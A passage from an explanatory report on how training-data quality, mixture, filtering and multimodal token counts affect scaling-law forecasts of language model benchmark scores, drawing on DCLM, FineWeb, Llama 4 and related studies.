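*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compares the MMLU scores of models of almost the same size. The researchers trained their own on DCLM-Baseline, a heavily filtered collection of web pages. Guessing on MMLU gives a score of 25%.

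| Model | Parameters | Tokens | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 27.4% |
| Llama 2 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.8% |
| DCLM-Baseline, short run | 7 billion | 0.28 trillion | 50.8% |
| MAP-Neo | 7 billion | 4.5 trillion | 57.1% |
| DCLM-Baseline with added code and maths | 7 billion | 2.6 trillion | 63.7% |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 66.2% |

The token count is somewhat informative here, since the model with the most data has the highest score. But the short run beat Llama 2 with a seventh of the tokens, and Falcon scored barely above chance with more than three times as many tokens as the short run. The short run's advantage over Llama 2 also depends on the test. Its average over 53 tasks, adjusted for guessing, was 31.8, lower than Llama 2's 34.1.

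### How filtering works

In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) documented each step in turning Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, into training data. They extracted the text from 96 snapshots of the web, blocked adult sites, kept pages in English and removed highly repetitive pages. Next, they removed duplicates by comparing the five-word sequences in each pair of documents, treating documents at least about 75% similar as copies, and keeping one from each group. They then used simple rules to remove more junk, such as pages containing "lorem ipsum" placeholder text.

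For a smaller dataset called FineWeb-Edu, a language model rated sample pages for educational value, and a classifier trained on those ratings predicted scores for the remaining pages. *GneissWeb* (2025) notes that the dataset's size depends on the minimum score required to keep a page.

| Stage | Tokens left | Text band on the EU form |
|---|---|---|
| After basic filters | 36 trillion | Top |
| After deduplication within each snapshot | 20 trillion | Top |
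| After further rules (FineWeb) | 15 trillion | Top |
| Educational score of 2 or more | 5.4 trillion | Middle |
| Educational score of 3 or more (FineWeb-Edu) | 1.3 trillion | Middle |

Models trained on FineWeb-Edu did far better on tests of knowledge and reasoning than models trained on the same amount of FineWeb. A developer that switched from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu would move down a band.

Removing text doesn't always help, though, and deduplication can delete good pages because they tend to get copied. When Penedo and colleagues deduplicated across all the snapshots at once, only 4 trillion tokens remained, and models trained on them were hardly better than models trained on text with the duplicates left in. In one old snapshot, the tenth of the text that remained was worse than the nine-tenths that was removed, with more adverts and lists of keywords.

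The choice of classifier can matter as much as the amount of text it removes. Li and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell good pages from ordinary ones, and kept the top-scoring 10% of pages from each. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 35.7 on a group of 22 tasks when the examples of good text came from Wikipedia, and another scored 41.0 when they were a mixture of instructions and popular explanations from Reddit. Both models were trained on the same number of tokens.

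A developer's available compute also affects how much text it keeps. The developers of A.X K2, a South Korean language model, had about 16.2 trillion candidate tokens but lacked the compute to train on all of them, according to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). They chose the part they considered most useful and saved the hardest material for the later stages of training.

### The mixture

Developers also decide how much of each kind of text to include, and this choice can change a model's benchmark scores even when parameter and token counts stay the same. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces BETR, a method that ranks web pages by their similarity to the practice questions of chosen benchmarks. The researchers used it to build a separate dataset for each of ten benchmarks, then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens from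 each. The model whose data resembled MMLU questions scored 53.0% on MMLU, while the one whose data resembled Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, scored 26.2%. On TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz, the ten models' scores ranged from 15.6% to 48.8%.

Adding respected sources can make a model worse. Li and colleagues replaced a third of a model's web data with Wikipedia, books, scientific papers, code and answers from Stack Exchange. This raised the model's score from 23.7 to 25.9 when the web data was C4, an older and lightly filtered dataset, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 when the web data was DCLM-Baseline. On the EU form, developers report which kinds of source they used but not the proportions, so a forecaster couldn't tell whether the added sources had helped or harmed the model.

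### What better data is worth

Researchers often express the benefit of better data as a compute multiplier. If a model trained on dataset A needs half as much compute to reach a given score as one trained on dataset B, A's multiplier relative to B is 2. For a fixed model size, the number of training tokens needed falls by the same factor.

In Li and colleagues' tests of 7-billion-parameter models, 140 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline gave about the same MMLU score as 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. Later datasets improved on DCLM-Baseline. In *FLUX*, Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues (2026) needed 39 billion tokens to match a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 60 billion tokens of DCLM data. BETR's multipliers come from curves fitted to more than 500 models, which makes them more reliable than a comparison of two runs, but the method had an advantage because it targeted the same benchmarks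 the researchers used for scoring.

The longest comparison, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, pairs public datasets from 2019 to 2025 with public model designs from the same years. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, the newer data gave a multiplier of 12.0 and the newer designs gave a multiplier of 3.7.

| Better data | Compared with | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| FLUX | DCLM-Baseline | 1.5 |
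| BETR | DCLM-Baseline | 1.8 to 2.5 |
| DCLM-Baseline | FineWeb-Edu | About 2 |
| BETR | The same pool without further filtering | 4.7 |
| Best public dataset of 2025 in the podcast's test | Public dataset of 2019 | 12.0 |

The twelvefold figure is probably too high for large models. The test models used less than a ten-thousandth of Llama 2-70B's compute, and the podcast's essay itself suggests that small models benefit more from careful selection because they have little capacity to waste. The essay also used ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) uses an estimate from earlier literature of only about threefold for improved datasets.

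If better data works like extra compute, Mertens and colleagues' equation implies that a multiplier of 4.7 would raise a score of 50% to about 63%. This is similar to the gain from training a model of fixed size on 50 trillion tokens instead of 12 trillion. Frontier developers all filter their data, so the difference between two of them is likely to be smaller. Multipliers of 1.5 to 2.5 would add about 3 to 8 points.

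A twelvefold gain over six years is about 1.5-fold a year. A forecast that uses release date already includes the average improvement in data, but it can't include differences between developers that release models in the same month.

### Why larger models need less filtering

A filter that helps a small model may limit a large one, because a large model can learn from mediocre text without losing much of what it learned from good text. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* found that it was best to keep the top 3% of the pool at 10²⁰ FLOP and the top 30% at 10²³.

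Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, compared training on filtered and unfiltered web data. They drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, which kept between 2.1% and 50.4% of it. A model with 15 million parameters did better on four of the filtered versions than on the full sample, however long it trained. With enough training, models with 330 million parameters or more did best on the full sample. Adding web pages with all their words in random order also improved a 330-million-parameter model, perhaps because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still appeared together.

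This doesn't mean developers should stop filtering now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their web collection would outperform training on a filtered version only at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times their figure for the largest training runs. The estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens and doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models or post-training.

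Being able to repeat data is another reason to keep a strict filter for now. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* reports that up to ten passes over a strictly filtered dataset can beat one pass over a collection ten times as large. At ten passes, both runs process the same number of tokens, but the better one uses a tenth as many unique tokens. The EU form's count is closer to unique tokens than to tokens processed.

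Together, these results complicate comparisons between a developer's successive models. A developer with more compute has reason to loosen its filters, so its token total can grow while the average quality of a token falls. A forecaster who treats the added tokens as equal to the old ones would then overestimate the new model's capabilities.

### Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3

Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick both use 17 billion parameters for each token. According to the model card on Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* page, Meta trained Scout on about 40 trillion tokens and Maverick on about 22 trillion. Yet Meta's *Llama 4* page lists a higher MMLU-Pro score for Maverick. The table also includes DeepSeek-V3, with the MMLU-Pro score DeepSeek reported when it released the model in December 2024. The table's compute figures equal 6*ND*.

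| | Llama 4 Scout | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 40 trillion | 22 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Active parameters | 17 billion | 17 billion | 37 billion |
| Total parameters | 109 billion | 400 billion | 671 billion |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| MMLU-Pro | 74.3% | 80.5% | 75.9% |

Scout was trained on the most tokens and with the most compute, but it has the lowest score. It also trailed Maverick by 10.6 points on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and by 4 points on MMMU, a test of reasoning about images, though the two tied at reading documents. Given Maverick's score and the ratio of the two models' compute, Mertens and colleagues' equation would predict about 83.5% for Scout on MMLU-Pro, which is 9 points too high.

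Better data might explain Maverick's lead, but so might its size. Maverick has 128 experts in each mixture-of-experts layer and Scout has 16, so Maverick has nearly four times as many total parameters. With the original Chinchilla constants, Scout's loss should be 0.012 lower than Maverick's if we count active parameters, but 0.014 higher if we count total parameters. Counting total parameters also puts DeepSeek-V3 just behind Maverick and well ahead of Scout, which matches the order of their scores. Three models can't settle which count is right, but they show that token count alone can give the wrong order even when active parameters are equal.

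Another difference is distillation. *Llama's Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* reports that Meta trained Maverick partly on the outputs of Llama 4 Behemoth, a much larger model. Meta describes Behemoth as a teacher for its new models in general, so it may have trained Scout this way too. Filtering is harder to assess because Meta removed 95% of a dataset for Behemoth without identifying the dataset.

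The totals also count different kinds of data. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* describes the Llama 4 tokens as multimodal data, whereas DeepSeek-V3 is a text model. DeepSeek and Meta each tested their own models, so small differences between the models' MMLU-Pro scores mean little.

### Training on the test task

Data can also raise a benchmark score without a matching rise in general ability. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call one cause of this "training on the test task", in which the developer prepares the model for a kind of test without leaking the test's answers into the training data. The developer might add question-and-answer exercises to pre-training, or choose the data mixture that gives the best benchmark scores.

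One study tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by 7 percentage points on MMLU and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. The researchers then trained every model on the same data, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions before MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and both gaps shrank to half a point.

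Equal preparation could hide a real advantage of the newer models, so the team also changed the format of the tests. On two other benchmarks, ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant lead when the team scored them by which answer they rated the most probable continuation of the text. When the team listed the options with letters instead, newer models led by 11 to 12 points. On MMLU, the lead almost disappeared when the team removed the letters. The newer models had mostly become better at multiple-choice tests and didn't necessarily have more knowledge.

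The evidence for mathematics is weaker, because no change of format separates skill from familiarity. Someone who uses a model as released also benefits from the practice its developer has already given it. But the adjustment makes a large difference to comparisons over time. It cut the best models' apparent progress since November 2023, at a given amount of compute, to about a sixth of the unadjusted figure.

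BETR selected training data to match ten standard benchmarks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens of this data scored 1.7 points higher on those benchmarks than one trained on DCLM-Baseline, but 2.1 points lower on 39 others.

Very little data is enough to do this. The multiple-choice questions that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used came to 30 million tokens, which would be 0.0003% of a 10-trillion-token dataset. If a score looks too high for a model's compute, a forecaster therefore can't tell from the token total whether the model was trained on better data in general or on more questions like those in the test.

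The adjustment also makes scores easier to predict. Among the older models, compute explained 63% of the variation in MMLU scores before any preparation and 95% after 64,000 practice questions. A token count that helps establish a model's compute would thus be a better guide to its adjusted score than to the score its developer advertises. Anyone can make this adjustment by fine-tuning an open-weight model, but outsiders rarely have the access needed to fine-tune the newest closed models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) presents a version that needs only one practice example, though it still requires retraining each model. This version also made the rankings of models on two mathematics tests agree much better.

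### Putting quality into a scaling law

A forecaster could correct the published token total if a formula could convert tokens of different quality into a common unit. In *Scaling Laws Revisited*, Subramanyam and Chen (2025) add a quality score, *Q*, to the Chinchilla law. They varied quality by corrupting the training data, so they knew how much noise each dataset contained. Nobody has a comparable measurement of quality differences between real web pages, and the EU form doesn't require one.

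Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *InfoLaw*, work with real web text. They rank pages with two quality classifiers, divide them into six groups from best to worst, and estimate how much information a model gains from each group:

*I* = Σ *f* × *M* × log *K* × (1 − e^(−λ*R*/log *K*))

The sum runs over the six groups. *M* is the number of unique tokens that the developer uses from a group, *R* is how many times it repeats them, and *f* is the information in each token. *K* is the total number of tokens seen, and λ grows with the size of the model. The last factor makes each repeat worth less than the one before. The loss then follows from the total information:

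*L* = 3.74 / *I*^0.044

In the fitted law, a token is worth about 40% as much as one from the next higher quality group. Suppose two developers train the same model on the same number of tokens without repeating any, but one uses the best fifth of a crawl and the other uses everything except the worst fifth. The first dataset contains about 2.8 times as much information, which lowers the predicted loss by 4.4%, whereas doubling the token count lowers it by about 3%. Not knowing which dataset a developer used would therefore add more error to a prediction of loss than a twofold uncertainty in the token count.

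Liu and colleagues fitted the law to 27 training runs with up to 1.2 billion parameters and tested it on new mixtures and on models with up to 7 billion parameters, trained on up to 425 billion tokens. Its predictions of loss were off by 0.15% on average and 0.96% at most. Because loss changes slowly in this formula, an error of 0.96% in loss is equivalent to misjudging the information by about a quarter. On 25 random mixtures for the 1.2-billion-parameter model, the correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.76, which is high enough to reject poor mixtures but too low to rank similar ones. When the team trained models on many more tokens per parameter, the results fell on a separate, roughly parallel line, and the team has no theoretical explanation for the shift.

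A developer can supply every input to this law, but an outsider would need to find out the model's size, the number of unique tokens in each quality group and how often the developer repeated them. They would also need new values of *f* for code, licensed books and rewritten text, since the team fitted the law to English web pages. Even open-weight developers seldom publish enough. Stanford CRFM, for example, gave Meta a score of zero on disclosure of the main public datasets behind Llama 4. Outsiders can do the calculation when a developer releases the dataset itself, as Li and colleagues did with DCLM-Baseline, because anyone can then run the classifiers on the pages.

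## Counts of images, audio and video

To get a single total from the EU form, a forecaster has to convert numbers of images and hours of audio and video into tokens. The conversion is easy for anyone who knows how the developer encodes the data. But the result only measures how much data the model processed, and a model doesn't learn the same things from a token of video as from a token of text.

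### Converting images and hours into tokens

A model can read an image as a grid of small patches, each taking the place of one token. *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) uses images resized to 224 × 224 pixels and cut into patches of 14 × 14 pixels, which makes 256 patches per image. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues, 2023) uses 1,024 tokens per image, and *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) allows up to 1,536.

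Aghajanyan and colleagues used 50 tokens for each second of sound, while *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (Khandelwal, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) used 40. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026) took one frame from each second of video and encoded it as an image.

A developer can also train on a transcript instead of the recording. An hour of continuous speech at 150 words a minute contains 9,000 words, or about 12,000 tokens using the rule of thumb that a token is 0.75 words.

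The table applies these rates to the smallest amounts in the EU's top bands.

| Data | Encoding | Tokens | Share of 10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours of audio | Transcripts | 12 billion | 0.1% |
| 1 million hours of audio | Sound, 40 tokens a second | 144 billion | 1.4% |
| 1 million hours of audio | Sound, 50 tokens a second | 180 billion | 1.8% |
| 1 billion images | 256 tokens each | 256 billion | 2.6% |
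| 1 billion images | 1,024 tokens each | 1.0 trillion | 10% |
| 1 million hours of video | One frame a second, 256 tokens each | 0.92 trillion | 9% |
| 1 million hours of video | One frame a second, 1,024 tokens each | 3.7 trillion | 37% |

The choice of encoding changes the audio total by a factor of 15, and the form has no field for it. The top bands also have no upper limit, so video could be a minor addition to a model's training data or most of it. At 256 tokens a frame, about 11 million hours of video would equal 10 trillion text tokens.

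OpenAI's reported hours for GPT-6 Astra may be especially misleading, because OpenAI used at least part of the audio and video as text. One entry on its form describes "audiovisual content used through captions, transcripts, metadata, or related text representations", and doesn't mention sound or frames. An hour of video provides about 920,000 tokens as frames but only about 12,000 as a transcript, which also leaves out tone of voice, music and movement. The reported hours overstate how much the model learned from sound and pictures, and outsiders can't tell by how much.

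Adding up the published sizes of named datasets can overstate how much data a model was trained on. For Apertus 1.5, the Swiss National AI Institute names one dataset of about a billion captioned images and others of 100 million and 85 million, but it ticks the band for at most 1 billion images. It filtered the datasets before training and used only parts of some of them.

### Scaling laws for several modalities

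Aghajanyan and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla scaling law separately to seven kinds of data, including text, images, speech and computer code. In their fits, doubling the number of tokens reduces the part of the loss that depends on data quantity by 9% for images, 14% for text and 20% for code. A forecaster who correctly converted every image to tokens would therefore still need a different formula for each kind of data.

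The team then trained models on equal amounts of two modalities and fitted a law for the pair:

*L* = (*L*₁ + *L*₂)/2 − *S* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/(*D*₁ + *D*₂)ᵝ

*L*₁ and *L*₂ are the losses the law predicts for each modality alone, and *S* is the maximum gain from what the two have in common. The last two terms represent competition between the modalities, which shrinks as the model and dataset grow. Training on both modalities together can therefore worsen predictions in a small model but improve them in a large one. For speech and text, the law predicted that reaching the break-even point with the least compute would take 28 billion parameters and 45 billion training tokens. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on about 50 billion tokens, and it predicted speech and text better, on average, than separate models of the same size.

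Frontier models train on at least 200 times as many tokens, so this law suggests that competition matters less for them. But the team tested only equal mixtures, and a frontier developer may use far more text than sound.

Shukor and colleagues trained 457 models, most of them on images and text together from the start. They fitted the Chinchilla law using the total number of tokens, counting text and image tokens together. The fitted exponents were about 0.30 for parameters and 0.34 for data, close to the respective values of 0.34 and 0.28 for text alone. The fitted law predicted the loss of an 8-billion-parameter model, larger than any used in the fit, with an average error of 0.55%.

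So adding image and text tokens together can work when the mixture is fixed. When the team varied the shares of captioned images, illustrated documents and plain text, the exponent for parameters ranged from 0.25 to 0.33, so an outsider who doesn't know the shares can't choose the right constants. The team left open how far its findings about loss carry over to test scores.

Khandelwal and colleagues studied text, images and audio together, in 268 experiments with mixture-of-experts models of up to 8.3 billion parameters. Their law gives each modality its own effective data:

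*D*′ = *U* × φ × e^(Σ *vh*)

*U* is the number of unique tokens in the modality, and φ adjusts for repetition. The sum covers the other modalities. For each one, *h* is its share of all training tokens, and *v* is positive if that modality helps and negative if it interferes. For the effect of images on text, *v* was −0.56, so in a mixture of 1 trillion text tokens and 100 billion image tokens, the images would cancel out the benefit of about 51 billion text tokens. Audio had no clear effect on text.

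The team tested the law on three further training runs. Eight of its nine predictions of loss were within 2.6% of the true value. The exception was the text loss of a model trained first on text alone and then on a mixture that was one-fifth text. That loss rose sharply and didn't settle.

Repeating images and audio was less useful than repeating text. According to the fitted law, repeating a set of images without limit is worth only as much as adding one equally large set of fresh images. For audio, the limit is 1.76 sets. Five passes over 5 billion tokens of images or audio were no better than one pass over about 15 billion. If this holds for larger models, not knowing the number of epochs matters less for images and audio than for text, because the effective data is at most two or three times the unique data. The researchers caution that mixture-of-experts models may be especially prone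 to overfitting on repeated data.

### Hours of audio and speech recognition

The number of hours of audio is a better guide to a narrow ability such as speech recognition. Researchers usually measure it by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing or added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (2022) introduced Whisper, a speech-recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of transcribed audio, and compared it with versions trained on less.

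| Increase in training data | Effect on speech recognition |
|---|---|
| 3,000 to 13,000 hours | Rapid improvement in English |
| 13,000 to 54,000 hours | Much slower improvement in English |
| Up to 54,000 hours | Error rate across many languages falls along a power law |
| 54,000 to 680,000 hours | Error rate across many languages falls by only 7 more points |

The last step increased the amount of data more than 12-fold. The slowdown in English might mean that the model was approaching human accuracy, but the paper also raises the possibility that larger datasets may bring little further benefit.

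These results suggest that the lowest EU audio band is the most informative. Its upper limit of 10,000 hours falls in the range where English recognition was improving fastest, so a specialised model in that band may well have room for large gains. The top band starts above the largest dataset in the Whisper experiments, by which point extra hours made much less difference. But being in the top band doesn't guarantee good speech recognition, since the hours could include music or recordings without transcripts, and the form doesn't show how many hours are in each language.

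*OWLS* (Chen, Tian and colleagues, 2025) examines both hours of audio and model size, using speech models with 0.25 billion to 18 billion parameters trained on up to 360,000 hours of public recordings in 150 languages. It reports that scaling laws reliably predicted final performance, and that scaling up improved results for languages with little data.

The choice of recordings matters too. *OLMoASR* (2025) discusses an earlier attempt to reproduce Whisper with a mix of academic datasets and concludes from the results that dataset composition plays a central role, even when developers improve the model's design or training method.

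A general-purpose model may also learn less from the same recordings than a specialised one. Under Khandelwal and colleagues' scaling law, each modality has fewer parameters effectively available when it shares a model with others. A modality that makes up a tenth of the training tokens can effectively use about 66% of the parameters if it is text, 47% if it is images and 19% if it is audio. Whisper's results therefore can't be applied directly to a chatbot trained on the same number of hours of audio.

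### What a count says about other abilities

The list of modalities on the form is a reasonable guide to which inputs a model can handle. A model whose developer reports over a billion training images can probably read images, and one whose developer marks audio "Not applicable" probably can't process audio. The number of images or hours adds little, and it doesn't show what kinds of output a model can produce. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra's training data as designed for a "text-output model with multimodal understanding capabilities", so a forecaster shouldn't expect the model to generate images, even though it trained on more than a billion.

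Tong and colleagues found that training on pairs of images and text was essential for answering questions about images, and that raw video could not replace them. The form's image and video bands don't distinguish paired from unpaired data.

The order of training also matters. *Scaling Laws for Vision-Language Fusion* (Liew, Suzuki and Tokui, 2026) compares versions of a 1-billion-parameter model that each received the same numbers of text and captioned-image tokens, 56 billion in total. The versions differed only in when the images started. Mixing images in from the beginning gave a loss of 0.97 on captions and 3.03 on text, while starting them late gave 0.90 on captions and 3.16 on text. Scores on three visual tests showed no consistent relationship with caption loss, so a forecaster who knew both the token counts and the caption loss would still have struggled to predict which version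 did best on those tests.

The evidence for an effect on general reasoning is weak. Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with one trained on the same amount of text plus 520 billion tokens of video. The added video made the model slightly better at predicting web text and slightly worse at predicting a collection of notes. Under the Chinchilla law, doubling the text instead would have cut the data term by 18%.

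Wu and colleagues found some transfer from images to text tasks. They trained models on 250 billion text tokens, with or without 75 billion tokens of images and accompanying text. The largest model, with 3 billion active parameters, averaged 46.0% on 16 text-only benchmarks with the images and 44.8% without, which the researchers call broadly comparable. The gains were clearer on written questions about mazes and maps, and they grew with model size. Training on images may therefore improve spatial reasoning even on tests without pictures. But the model with images also used about 30% more training compute.

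Researchers disagree on whether an image token helps or harms a model's ability with text. Liew and colleagues estimate that a token of captioned-image data is worth 0.44 of a text token, not counting a separate penalty for changing the data mixture. An example from Khandelwal and colleagues implies that each image token cancels out about half a text token. Their models also learned to generate images, which might explain part of the difference.

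How much this disagreement matters depends on the amount of video. The table shows how predicted text loss changes when a developer adds video to 10 trillion text tokens for a model with 400 billion active parameters. The predictions use the original Chinchilla constants and assume 256 tokens per second of video. The middle column applies Khandelwal and colleagues' image estimates to video.

| Video added | If video interferes with text | If video is as good as text |
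|---|---|---|
| 1 million hours | +0.002 | −0.002 |
| 50 million hours | +0.019 | −0.036 |

At 1 million hours, either assumption changes the loss by less than a tenth of the predicted gain from raising text from 10 trillion to 40 trillion tokens. At 50 million hours, the losses predicted under the two assumptions differ by more than that gain. The interference estimates are also least reliable at that scale, because text would make up less than a fifth of the mixture, and Khandelwal and colleagues' law failed in a similar case.

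The safest approach is to leave video tokens out of the data term for text but include them when estimating compute. If the model processed all 50 million hours of video as frames, the video would multiply its training compute by 5.6, and a forecast of general ability based on that total would be too high.

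## From predicted loss to benchmark scores

A forecaster who knows a model's parameter count and token count can predict its loss, but most people care about its benchmark scores. The usual method has two steps. A scaling law such as the Chinchilla law turns parameters and tokens into a loss, and a second curve turns the loss into a score:

score = *b* + *a* / (1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

*L* is the loss, *b* is the score from guessing, *a* is the most a model can gain above *b*, *L*₀ is the loss at which a model has made half that gain, and *k* sets the steepness of the curve. The curve is S-shaped, so weak models score near chance, strong ones near the maximum, and most of the improvement happens in between.

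Comparing Gopher and Chinchilla, two DeepMind models with similar compute, gives a rough idea of the curve's steepness. With the original constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss was 0.057 lower than Gopher's, and it scored 67.6% on MMLU, compared with Gopher's 60.0%. A curve from 0% to 100% through those two points has a *k* of about 5.8. Raising training data from 10 trillion to 40 trillion tokens cuts the predicted loss of a 400-billion-parameter model by 0.030. On this curve, that would raise a score from 50% to 54%, or from 90% to 91.5%.

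Mertens and colleagues' equation, which predicts MMLU-Pro scores directly from compute, gives a gain of about 12 points from 50% for the same fourfold increase. The estimates differ partly because the tests differ and because two old models are weak evidence for a curve. A more general reason is that released models with more compute have often also had better data and more post-training, so the effect of compute in an equation fitted to them may include some of those gains. The Chinchilla law covers only the effect of more tokens of the same kind.

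### Models built to one recipe

Two-step forecasts work best when all the models share a recipe, meaning the same data mix, design and training method. Gadre and colleagues trained their 104 models on three datasets, with one recipe for each. They found that the average share of wrong answers over 17 tasks fell smoothly with loss:

error = ε − *k*e^(−γ*L*)

The three constants ε, *k* and γ come from fitting the curve to small models. The team fitted both steps to six models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, then predicted the results of a model with 6.9 billion. The large model took about 20 times as much compute to train as the six small ones combined. The table shows how far each prediction missed, as a percentage of the true error rate.

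| Training data | ARC-Easy | LAMBADA | OpenBookQA | HellaSwag | Average of 17 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 29.0% | 15.0% | 16.8% | 79.6% | 0.1% |
| RedPajama | 5.2% | 14.4% | 8.4% | 25.7% | 0.05% |
| RefinedWeb | 26.1% | 16.6% | 1.9% | 82.0% | 2.9% |

The forecasts are very accurate for averages across tasks but not for single tasks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely ending to a short passage, a miss of 80% means that if the model got 30% of the questions wrong, the forecast was that it would get either 6% or 54% wrong. The accuracy of the averages is also fragile. Leaving the 1.4-billion-parameter model out of the fit raised the miss on the RedPajama average from 0.05% to 10.6%.

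Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, predicted single tasks more accurately. Their first step predicts loss on the task itself, based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer, rather than general loss. They trained a "ladder" of small models with about 1% of the compute used for their two target models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion tokens. On four multiple-choice tasks, the forecasts for both targets were within 2 points of the actual scores. On four other tasks, the average error was 6.9 points, and scores often fluctuated a lot during training.

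The targets had roughly 400 to 600 tokens per parameter, so the method can work for heavily over-trained models. But it requires a ladder of small models trained on the same data as the large one, which a developer can build but an outsider usually can't.

### Going straight from compute to scores

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, leave out the loss altogether. The team, at Apple, fitted a direct law:

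−log *Q* = *A*/*C*ᵅ

*C* is training compute, and *A* and α are constants for each benchmark. *Q* is the share of correct answers, rescaled so that guessing counts as zero. On a test with four options, a score of 62.5% becomes a *Q* of 50%. If ten times the compute raises *Q* from 40% to 60%, −log *Q* falls by 44%. The law predicts another 44% fall for the next tenfold increase, which brings *Q* to 75%.

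The team ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters, trained on up to 350 billion tokens, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. They fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and then predicted the scores of runs up to 6.7 times as large.

| Method | Average error on the larger runs |
|---|---|
| Direct law | 1.5 points |
| Direct law with a bend in the curve | 2.0 points |
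| Two steps, with a straight line from loss to score | 4.4 points |
| Two steps, with an S-curve from loss to score | 4.7 points |

Krajewski and colleagues blame the two-step results on compounding errors, since a small error in the predicted loss grows when the second curve converts it into a score. On the curve through Gopher and Chinchilla, an error of 0.01 in the loss would move a score near 50% by 1.4 points. The direct law's own error ranged from half a point on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K, the set of school-level mathematics problems.

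The direct law doesn't need a token count, but only because every model in that test had 20 tokens per parameter. Recent open models range from 39 to more than 2,000. For models with different ratios, the team replaced compute with parameters and tokens:

−log *Q* = *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

The formula has the same shape as the Chinchilla law but no floor, because the team assumed a perfect model would answer every question correctly. Some benchmarks contain mislabelled or ambiguous questions, so the team also offers a version with a ceiling below 100%. The version without a floor had an average error of 1.8 points on held-out runs, which were either the largest runs or those with 160 tokens per parameter, the highest ratio in the experiments.

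All these constants depend on the training data. When the team trained models only on C4, a collection of general web text, scores on general questions still rose predictably with compute, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. A token count alone doesn't show whether the training data included mathematics and code.

### Whether the split into parameters and tokens helps

Even when a forecaster knows the total compute, splitting it into parameters and tokens might improve the forecast. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, using Pythia, a family of open models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers published copies of each model saved at many stages of training, along with the number of tokens seen by each stage.

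The team gave these models 128 problems from GSM8K and 128 from MATH, the set of competition problems, and let them try each problem many times. They measured the pass rate, the chance that at least one of a given number of attempts succeeds. They then fitted one law based on compute alone and another based on parameters and tokens:

−log(pass rate) = *E* + *A*/*C*ᵅ

−log(pass rate) = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

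Each law has separate constants for each number of attempts. Across all the models, the law that uses parameters and tokens fitted the GSM8K results more closely than the law that uses only compute. The team then backtested both laws on the model trained with the most compute, which had 12 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. In this test, splitting compute into parameters and tokens did not significantly improve the predictions. It helped slightly when the models had few attempts at each problem, but not when they had many.

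Both laws became reliable only when the fit included models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute. Even then, the compute law's prediction of −log(pass rate) was off by around 10% for a single attempt. If the true pass rate was 5%, an error of that size would give a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

The team also proved how the two laws are related. For each compute budget, the compute law gives the best result that any split between parameters and tokens could achieve. Any other split incurs a "misallocation penalty", which is all that the split can add to a forecast based on compute. The target model had 25 tokens per parameter, close to the Chinchilla ratio of 20, so its penalty should be small. The backtest is weaker evidence about a model such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has nearly 2,500 tokens per active parameter.

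A third law predicted the pass rate from the probability that a model assigns to a correct worked solution, rather than from compute or data. Its constants stayed stable even when the team fitted them to models trained with 100,000 times less compute than the target, but its forecasts were about as accurate as those of the other laws.

### Tasks that don't follow a smooth curve

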